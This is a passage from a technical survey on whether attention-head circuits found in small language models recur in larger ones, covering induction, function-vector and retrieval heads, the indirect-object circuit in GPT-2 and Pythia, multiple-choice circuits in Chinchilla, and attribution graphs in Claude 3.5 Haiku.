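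Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that Wang and colleagues saw after ablating the name movers. Without the name movers, the model no longer copies "Mary", the right answer, so the negative heads stop suppressing it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads, but McDougall and colleagues present evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

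The evidence from larger models is thinner. Olsson and colleagues found that their models with more than 16 layers (2.7 and 13 billion parameters) contained a few heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. They left this finding unexplained. McDougall and colleagues say copy suppression explains these heads, but they ran their detailed tests on GPT-2 small. The earlier result does not establish that the heads in the larger models respond to a prediction of the token, which copy suppression requires. GPT-2 small also has such a head despite having only 12 layers, so either the model families differ or the two papers' tests identify different heads.

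### Retrieval heads

Some heads copy facts from far back in a long document. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which inserts a short answer (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text and then asks the model about it. A head counts as retrieving a token if the token is in the needle, gets more of the head's attention than any other token, and is the one the model is generating. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes it, a head's retrieval score is the overlap between the tokens it retrieves and the needle. A basic induction head finds a token by matching the one before it, which may not be enough in this test because the question need not repeat the words just before the answer.

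Wu and colleagues report that a model derived from another uses the same retrieval heads as the original. Their examples include Llama-2 7B after further training on long texts, and Qwen after training for chat. Heads can be matched by number here because the derived model starts with the original's weights. The result shows that the heads survive further training, but not that a separately trained model would develop the same ones. The score also doesn't establish that a head causes the model's output, since it records only that the head's attention coincides with that output. As indirect causal evidence, Wu and colleagues point to methods that compress a model's stored context and make the model lose facts, a loss they attribute to the removal of retrieval heads.

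### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

Some tasks require an answer that the model cannot copy from the prompt, such as "slow" after "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". Learning a task from a few examples like this is called few-shot learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They shuffled the example answers so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. For example, if the probability of "slow" rose from 0.05 to 0.12 (invented numbers), the head would score 0.07.

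Todd and colleagues selected the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Summing such heads' average outputs on a task gives a function vector, and adding this vector to a model's internal values can make the model perform the task without any useful examples. Not all ten heads attended like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens.

Researchers now had two candidate explanations for in-context learning, induction heads and function-vector heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models up to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score, then compared the top 2% on each. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was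 between 5% and 15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads. An experimenter who chooses which heads to remove by induction score alone may therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors.

To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt spared heads in the top 2% for function vectors when they ablated induction heads, and heads in the top 2% for induction when they ablated function-vector heads. They ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. They tested on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each, and every prompt had ten examples followed by a question. To avoid circularity, they identified function-vector heads on a separate set of 26 tasks.

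Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. With exclusion, the gap between the effects of removing the two types widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, the effects were similar. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

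Induction heads were still present in the larger models, with scores similar to those in small models. The highest score in each model rose slightly with size, while the average of the top 2% fell slightly. Induction heads clearly transfer from 70 million to 7 billion parameters by the test used to identify them, but over the same range their separate contribution to few-shot accuracy became hard to distinguish from that of random heads. A head type can persist while its importance for a behaviour shrinks, and researchers can detect this only by ablating the heads on the same task at each size. Yin and Steinhardt regard the result as a challenge to strong versions of universality.

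The trend is less certain for the smallest models. Pythia-70M has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B. Its function-vector scores were also very low, and it may be too small to form function-vector heads. Scores were very low in Llama 2 as well, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest might be due to differences in design. Across all the models, these scores showed no clear trend with size, so the growing importance of function-vector heads in the ablations does not correspond to higher scores on the test that identifies them.

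### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to a difference in what they measured. Olsson and colleagues distinguished few-shot learning from the drop in loss over the course of a text, and chose the drop in loss as the more general measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, they also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. This reconciles much of the evidence, but the advantage of induction heads shrank as models grew, so the results do not fully support the original hypothesis about large models.

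Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in newly trained models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. Again, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to shrink the drop in loss. Because the main comparison used models of similar depth and design, it supports the distinction between the two measures but not the trend with size.

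Kapl and colleagues also plotted the damage at each position in the text after removing 9% of the heads. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads stayed roughly level, while the damage from removing induction heads grew with position. This probably explains the split, because an effect that is equally large at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. The measure therefore largely misses the contribution of function-vector heads. In the standard model, removing these heads increased the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text.

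The other two models in the comparison reached the same depth in different ways. One started with four layers and grew during training by duplicating blocks of layers. The other ran one block of eight layers twice for each text it processed. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, these two models lost more than the standard one on both measures. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. The importance of induction heads can therefore depend on how a model is built, even when depth and training text are the same.

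### Whether the two types are separate mechanisms

Snapshots from the training of the Pythia models suggest that induction heads and function-vector heads are related. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that learning induction helps models learn a more effective mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also considered whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, but this is harder to reconcile with the large drop in accuracy after they removed function-vector heads with low induction scores.

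*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that partly resemble both types. Its task is addition with every answer one too high, as in "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5". A group of heads writes the extra step, "add one", at the equals sign of the new problem, and each head contributes a different part of it. This resembles an induction circuit, except that the heads carry over a function from the earlier examples instead of a token. Path patching in Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B gave results that the paper presents as promising evidence of the same mechanism. These heads don't have to copy a literal token, so the random-token test could miss them even if they work much like induction heads.

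## The indirect-object circuit in larger models

A larger model may have the same types of head as a small one but pass information between them differently. Indirect object identification (IOI) is a good task for testing this because Wang and colleagues described both the heads that GPT-2 small uses and the order in which information passes between them. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads turn attention away from it, and name movers copy the other name. Researchers have traced these steps in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They have also located IOI circuits in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the steps there are much less clear.

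### GPT-2 Medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters and 24 layers of 16 heads. The model ranked the correct name higher on all 1,000 prompts. Like Wang and colleagues, they used path patching to work backwards from the logits, and they found the same sequence of head types. Heads in layers 14 to 19 copy the correct name. Three heads in layers 12 and 13 reduce their attention to the repeated name, and these three depend on earlier induction and duplicate-token heads.

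The steps occur in the same order in GPT-2 Medium as in GPT-2 small, but their depths match only loosely. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8 of 12, which would correspond to layers 14 to 16 of the 24 in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Medium they are slightly earlier than that, though still later than layers 7 and 8.

The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1, helps the model, unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of the right answer. It attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", and it affected the logit difference more than any other head. The heads that control it (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) are mostly separate from those that control the other name movers, whereas in GPT-2 small both kinds of mover attend to the same name. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have the capacity to control the two kinds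 separately, but they did not test this.

### Repairing errors on a second task

Merullo and colleagues chose GPT-2 Medium because they wanted to compare IOI with the coloured-objects task, which GPT-2 small does badly. The prompt gives one worked example, lists three new objects (such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter), and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

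The circuit for this task also starts by detecting a repeated word, here "pencil", which appears in both the list and the question. Heads in layers 11 to 13, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, then carry information about the object the question asks about to the end of the prompt, where mover heads copy a colour. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

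For the comparison, each circuit consisted of the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. The other seven were the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover, used only for IOI, and three of the content gatherers, used only for the colour task. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared only three of its 18 components with the IOI circuit and four with the colour circuit, so not every pair of tasks overlaps this much. Late MLPs did most of the greater-than computation, as in GPT-2 small.

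The S-inhibition heads were also active in the colour task but did not help. They spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one, and over the answer to the worked example. The negative mover mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. Based on the S-inhibition heads' role in IOI, Merullo and colleagues predicted that making these heads attend to the wrong colours would fix many of the errors. They therefore forced the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

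| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors and changed the movers as the IOI account predicts. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that gained most tended to be those with the largest direct effect before the intervention (rank correlation of 0.69).

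This is stronger evidence than the resemblance between the circuits. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and researchers looking for a name mover or an S-inhibition head among them may find something that fits even if the model works differently. The prediction could easily have failed, because the S-inhibition heads might have worked only on names, or the movers might not have responded to them in a prompt with a different structure. The prediction also specified which later heads would change and in which direction, so an unrelated rise in accuracy would not have confirmed it.

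The change in the movers is more informative than the accuracy figures because the researchers directed the heads' attention to the incorrect colours, which the model had failed to identify itself. The negative mover lowers the score of any token it attends to, so directing it to wrong answers was almost certain to improve accuracy. The S-inhibition heads are a better test because they act mainly through other heads. One of them, head 12.3, also lowers the score of the token it attends to, but Merullo and colleagues found this effect too small to explain the improvement.

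They suggest that the model fails without help because the content gatherers and the S-inhibition heads are in nearly the same layers. The model may not have finished collecting information about the question before the S-inhibition heads act. A deeper model could have additional S-inhibition heads in later layers, which might partly explain why larger models do better on tasks like this.

In GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (about 1.6 billion), Merullo and colleagues traced only the last step, from the attention heads to the logits. They compared the ten most important heads for each task. In GPT-2 Large, five heads were on both lists, and all five were movers. In GPT-2 XL, the lists had no heads in common, although four heads on the IOI list acted as movers on both tasks and one acted as a negative mover on both. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, so several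 can have the same function, and the most important ones need not be the same for every task. The overlap in specific heads can therefore disappear as models grow, even when the types of head remain.

### Four tasks in the Pythia models

The GPT-2 results cover one fully trained model in detail and two others only in outline. Tigges and colleagues compared more model sizes in the Pythia family and followed each model through training. They used four simple tasks that researchers had already studied in other models.

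| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation | Prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | 70 | difference in logits |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | 70 | difference in logits |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 | 200 | difference in probability |
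| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | a plural verb, such as "are" | 200 | difference in probability |

Their method for finding circuits was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of corrupting a connection instead of measuring it by patching. In the basic version of the method, the estimate for a connection from part u to part v is

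score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · g

where z is the output of u on the normal prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient, which describes how the task score responds to a small change in the input of v. The model's gradients give the estimates for all connections at once. However, the response to a small change can be a poor guide to the response to a large one. EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted prompts.

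Tigges and colleagues ranked the connections by the absolute value of their scores and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this at every training snapshot for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, they tested only the behaviour.

All the models except the smallest ended training with similar scores, as expected on such easy tasks. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at a pace closer to the 160-million-parameter model's.

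### The three steps from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

For IOI, Tigges and colleagues went beyond finding circuits and measured how well the three-step account described each model. At every step they used path patching to measure the effect of each head, then calculated

share explained = effect of heads of the expected type / effect of all heads

using absolute effects, so that heads that help and heads that hurt do not cancel out. In an invented example, if the name movers and copy-suppression heads have a combined effect of 2.4 on the logits and all heads together have an effect of 3.2, the final step scores 75%. The same calculation then applies to the heads that influence the name movers, and to the heads that influence the S-inhibition heads.

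The scores were generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed fairly level through training once the circuit had formed. The 70-million-parameter model is absent because it does not learn the task.

The tests behind these scores were stricter for some types of head than for others. A head counted as an S-inhibition head, the middle step of the circuit, only if removing its information about position lowered the logit difference through the name movers, reduced their attention to the right name and increased their attention to the repeated name. For the final step, a head only had to score above 10% on a test of copying or copy suppression. For the earliest step, it needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, which the researchers then confirmed by examining its attention. The evidence for the middle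 step is therefore stronger than the evidence for the earliest one. A score just above 50% also leaves room for another mechanism that contributes nearly as much.

The models differed in some of the parts they used.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-160M | Larger Pythia models, to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and S-inhibition heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicate-token heads | yes | yes | no | yes |
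| Heads that lower a name's score | lower the right name | lower the repeated name | lower the repeated name | lower the repeated name |

Size alone cannot explain either difference. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of heads, but only GPT-2 small uses duplicate-token heads for IOI. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. In Pythia, both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often. GPT-2 Medium resembles Pythia in this respect, so model family alone does not explain the difference either. Someone who knew only GPT-2 small would have correctly expected the three steps in all of these models, but would have been wrong about whether copy-suppression heads help or hurt.

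### When the heads form and which heads do the work

Tigges and colleagues report that the other heads in these circuits, like induction heads, form at similar points in training across model sizes. Successor heads, which contribute to the greater-than task, appeared around the same time as induction heads, soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads developed over a similar period but at less regular speeds.

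Tigges and colleagues think these heads may limit how fast even large models learn the tasks. The match in timing supports this for the models in which they found circuits, but they did not check for that match in the two largest. The timing may also depend on the training text, which these models share. Tigges and colleagues think models may learn skills in order of how often the skills are useful in that text. If so, models of a different family, trained on different text, might form these heads at other times.

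Individual heads were less stable than the steps they carried out. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took on more of it. Task performance stayed level. Other heads seem to compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues did not study how. A list of heads can thus become outdated within a single training run, even while the three-step description remains accurate.

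The circuits of larger models kept more of the same components from one training snapshot to the next. The circuits of the 70- and 160-million-parameter models changed most abruptly, which is a drawback of using very small models as a guide. The pronoun circuits still sometimes changed substantially late in training.

### Circuit size

The circuits tended to contain more heads and MLPs in larger models. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components over all training snapshots and calculated its correlation with model size:

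| Task | Correlation with model size (r) |
|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 |
| Indirect object | 0.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 |

They conclude that heads do not become more specialized as models grow, but that more heads take on the same role. This fits the result for GPT-2 XL, where the two tasks relied on different mover heads. But the correlations rest on only six models, the Pythia sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the greater-than result does. Circuit size also varied a lot during training, with no clear pattern by task or model.

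A circuit may be larger simply because the model has more heads. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, about seven times as many as Pythia-160M, so a circuit could grow severalfold and still make up a smaller share of the model. The size of the circuit still matters to anyone analyzing it by hand, since three name movers are much easier to examine than thirty. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) mentions other work from 2025 that also found circuits in larger language models to be denser and harder to isolate.

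Models of the same size can have IOI circuits of different sizes too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same size that Stanford researchers trained from different random seeds. It defines circuit size as the fewest heads needed to reach a chosen performance threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 small needed four heads, and the other five needed two or three. The Stanford models calculate attention slightly differently from GPT-2 small, so the random seed may not be the only cause of the difference. With only one trained model at each size, as in the main Pythia family, researchers cannot separate this variation from an effect of scale.

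The definition of a circuit matters even more. Wang and colleagues listed 26 heads for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with four here, because they aimed to count every head that takes part, including backups and heads that make the correct answer less likely. Differences in head counts between papers are therefore not evidence that circuits grow with model size unless the papers used the same method and threshold.

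### Models of up to 8 billion parameters

The Pythia study leaves open whether the three steps hold above 2.8 billion parameters, in other families, or on tasks that small models cannot do. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Later researchers have applied the same circuit-finding method to IOI in larger models from other families, but mostly to test whether a small circuit exists rather than to find out what its parts do.

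In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits in four models. For each model, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and measured each circuit's faithfulness. Their score is the average distance between these values and 1, the full model's faithfulness, so the best possible score is 0.

| Model | Parameters | IOI accuracy | Distance, EAP-IG circuits | Distance, random circuits |
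|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 92% | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 99% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 83% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 71% | 0.01 | 0.74 |

A distance of 0.01 is possible only if faithfulness is close to 1 at nearly every circuit size except the very smallest. IOI in the 8-billion-parameter model therefore depends on a small share of its connections, as it does in GPT-2 small. That share is still a very large number of connections in Llama, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of heads. The lower accuracy of the two largest models does not necessarily mean they confuse the names. Mueller and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the model ranked it first among all tokens, and a model can rank a different word first while still ranking "Mary" above "John".

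These results don't establish that Llama uses S-inhibition heads or name movers, and Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from the larger models. Another part of their benchmark tests whether particular internal values carry the quantities that a proposed algorithm needs. For IOI, they ran this test only on the heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, and they left it to others to identify heads in the other three models.

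A single model may also have more than one IOI circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found that a circuit from one version of the IOI prompt often failed on another, both in GPT-2 small and in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and Crovella, 2026) reports that heads receive different signals depending on how the prompt is built. A fair comparison between a small and a large model therefore has to use the same prompts in both and check the signals passed between heads as well as the heads themselves.

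## Circuit analysis of abilities that small models lack

When researchers apply a method used on GPT-2 small to a much larger model, they may learn that the method still works but not whether the findings about GPT-2 small also hold in the larger model. They could test both for indirect object identification, because GPT-2 small performs that task. But some abilities appear only in larger models. A small model that cannot do a task has no working circuit for it that researchers could compare with the larger model's, so they can test only whether the method still gives usable results.

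### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tests circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads. The paper examines how Chinchilla answers questions from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends with "Answer: (", so the model has to produce a letter.

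They also tested two smaller models from the same family. They scored each model twice, once on the answer letter it gave the highest probability and once on the answer text. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

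The 7-billion-parameter model seems to store some of the answers but to be unable to match them to their letters. To check this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that require no knowledge, only picking out a given word fragment, such as "concent", from four lettered options. Only the largest model did better than chance. The smaller models' loss matched that of giving all four letters equal probability, so they had learned to answer with one of the letters but not how to pick the right one.

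Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models probably fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard for a neural network. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports this. It reports that a Llama 3 model with only 3 billion parameters was at least 90% accurate on a similar matching task, so size alone does not explain the failures.

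### Finding the components that produce the letter

To find the last steps of the circuit, Lieberum and colleagues used logit attribution. Because the residual stream is a running sum, each component's direct contribution to a letter is easy to separate from the rest:

direct effect on letter x = (W(x) · f) / RMS − the average of this quantity over A, B, C and D

Here f is the vector that the component writes at the last token, W(x) is the row of the output matrix for letter x, and RMS is the root mean square of the final residual stream. The model divides the residual stream by this value before computing logits. Subtracting the average removes components that raise all four letters equally. A single run of the model gives the direct effects of all 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs on a prompt, so this method takes much less compute than patching.

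In Chinchilla, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs, less than 1% of the model's components) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect, averaged over 128 prompts from six topics the model is good at. Lieberum and colleagues then patched all 45 at once from one question into another with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question, which confirms that together they carry the answer.

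The results for single components were harder to interpret. When the researchers patched components one at a time, each component's total effect only loosely matched its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this, but they suspected that later parts of the model compensate for some changes, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

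The 32 heads fall into groups according to where each one attends from the end of the prompt. Some attend to all four labels about equally, and some attend mostly to one fixed letter. Some late heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there. The correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right answer and raise its logit. Most of the 13 MLPs strongly promote only one or two letters. Much of the model's accuracy therefore comes from components that could not do the task on their own.

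A correct-letter head must get its information about the right answer from somewhere other than the label, because the label comes before the answer's text and a token in a transformer has no access to later tokens. Preliminary experiments pointed to a group of earlier heads, mainly head 24.18, which attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues call these heads content gatherers. The correct-letter heads use the content gatherers' output to find the matching label.

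This order of steps resembles the coloured-objects circuit in GPT-2 Medium, where content gatherers also bring information to the end of the prompt before mover heads copy a colour. So a pattern found in a smaller model can recur when a larger model does a task that models of the smaller size may be unable to do. But the resemblance is based on how two separate studies describe their heads. Researchers would have to run the same test on both models to show that the mechanism is the same.

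### What the correct-letter heads look for

An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token it could attend to, and it attends most where the two match best. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know what the correct-letter heads match. They collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four labels for 1,024 prompts, and split each into its average and a remainder:

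query · key = (q̄ + q′) · (k̄ + k′) = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

Here q̄ and k̄ are the averages, and q′ and k′ are the remainders on a particular prompt. Only the last term contained significant information about the correct label. The researchers then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured about 65% to 80% of the variation in the remainders, and attention computed from these three alone worked as well as attention computed from the full vectors.

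In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right answer. Any four cluster centres fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so the compression does not show what the directions represent. They could represent "first item" to "fourth item" in any list, or just the letters A to D.

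To distinguish these possibilities, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and applied the three directions they had found on the original ones.

| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | no significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | no significant difference |
| Random capitals as labels, such as O, E, B, P | one third to one half of the loss recovered |
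| Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | correct-letter heads seem to contribute nothing |

With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter, which weakens the match. The three directions therefore seem to represent partly position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D. The result for numbers is weaker evidence about the explanation, because Chinchilla itself did poorly with numbered answers. Lieberum and colleagues also wrote the head's operation as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that names such as "item number" are correct only to a first approximation. A reader could not learn from the code what the head does with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

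The methods therefore carried over better for locating components than for explaining what information those components use. Lieberum and colleagues describe their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and leave open whether other models use the same algorithm.

The LessWrong post offers some evidence on that point. It repeats the head attribution on Llama 3 models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. At both sizes, it finds heads that attend to the correct label, along with single-letter heads and late heads like those in Chinchilla. The 3-billion-parameter models can do the post's tasks, so they can be used to test whether a finding transfers between sizes. The post identifies the heads by their attention and direct effects, and does not ablate them.

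### How an attribution graph works

Researchers at Anthropic have since traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features as units instead of whole heads and MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to the model. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model and has not published the model's parameter count.

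The method depends on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use their few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already used them in models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and applied them to the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. Ameisen and colleagues added the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 are active per token.

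To build an attribution graph for one prompt, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the true MLP output, and they keep every head's attention fixed at the values from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The connection from feature s to feature t has the weight

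A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is, and w(s → t) is how strongly the output of s feeds the input of t through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The weights of all the connections into a feature add up to its total input.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it to the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. They then group related features by hand and label the groups. Since the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by suppressing or activating features in the original.

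### Results in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

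In another case, the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". In a separate test, changing these features affected the last word only if the researchers changed them at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

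Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in one model on particular prompts. The cases don't test whether a small model's circuit recurs in a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues come closer to testing this for addition, because they compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a small 18-layer model. For 36 + 59, one set of features in Haiku computes that the sum ends in 5, while another estimates its size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so only the last digit was wrong. The 18-layer model's graph has the same structure, although the patterns are less clear.

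### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They chose their published examples from the successes, and think that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the gap comes from the transcoder's errors. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, even though it had three times as many features. These figures measure the error in the predicted MLP outputs, not the share of the model's behaviour that the graphs leave unexplained. Running the transcoder without error terms is a more demanding test. In the 18-layer model, this gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts, which excluded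 the easiest predictions.

An error term has no incoming connections, so the researchers cannot trace the computation back past it. In the graph for a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

Even a replacement model with no errors could compute its outputs differently from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder represented them all in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model builds up its answer over many layers, the cross-layer graph does not show this. Their graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

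Another limitation is that the graphs take attention as given, so they show what a head copied but not why it attended there. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not how the heads found that word. Researchers had already explained that step in two-layer models as the work of induction heads. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows the model copying "B" from the right option, but not how it selected that option, a step Lieberum and colleagues had partly traced in Chinchilla with older methods.

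### Adding attention to the graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to address this. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream at both tokens into features, and then wrote a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a(i) × b(j) × (u(i) · W v(j)) + terms for biases and errors

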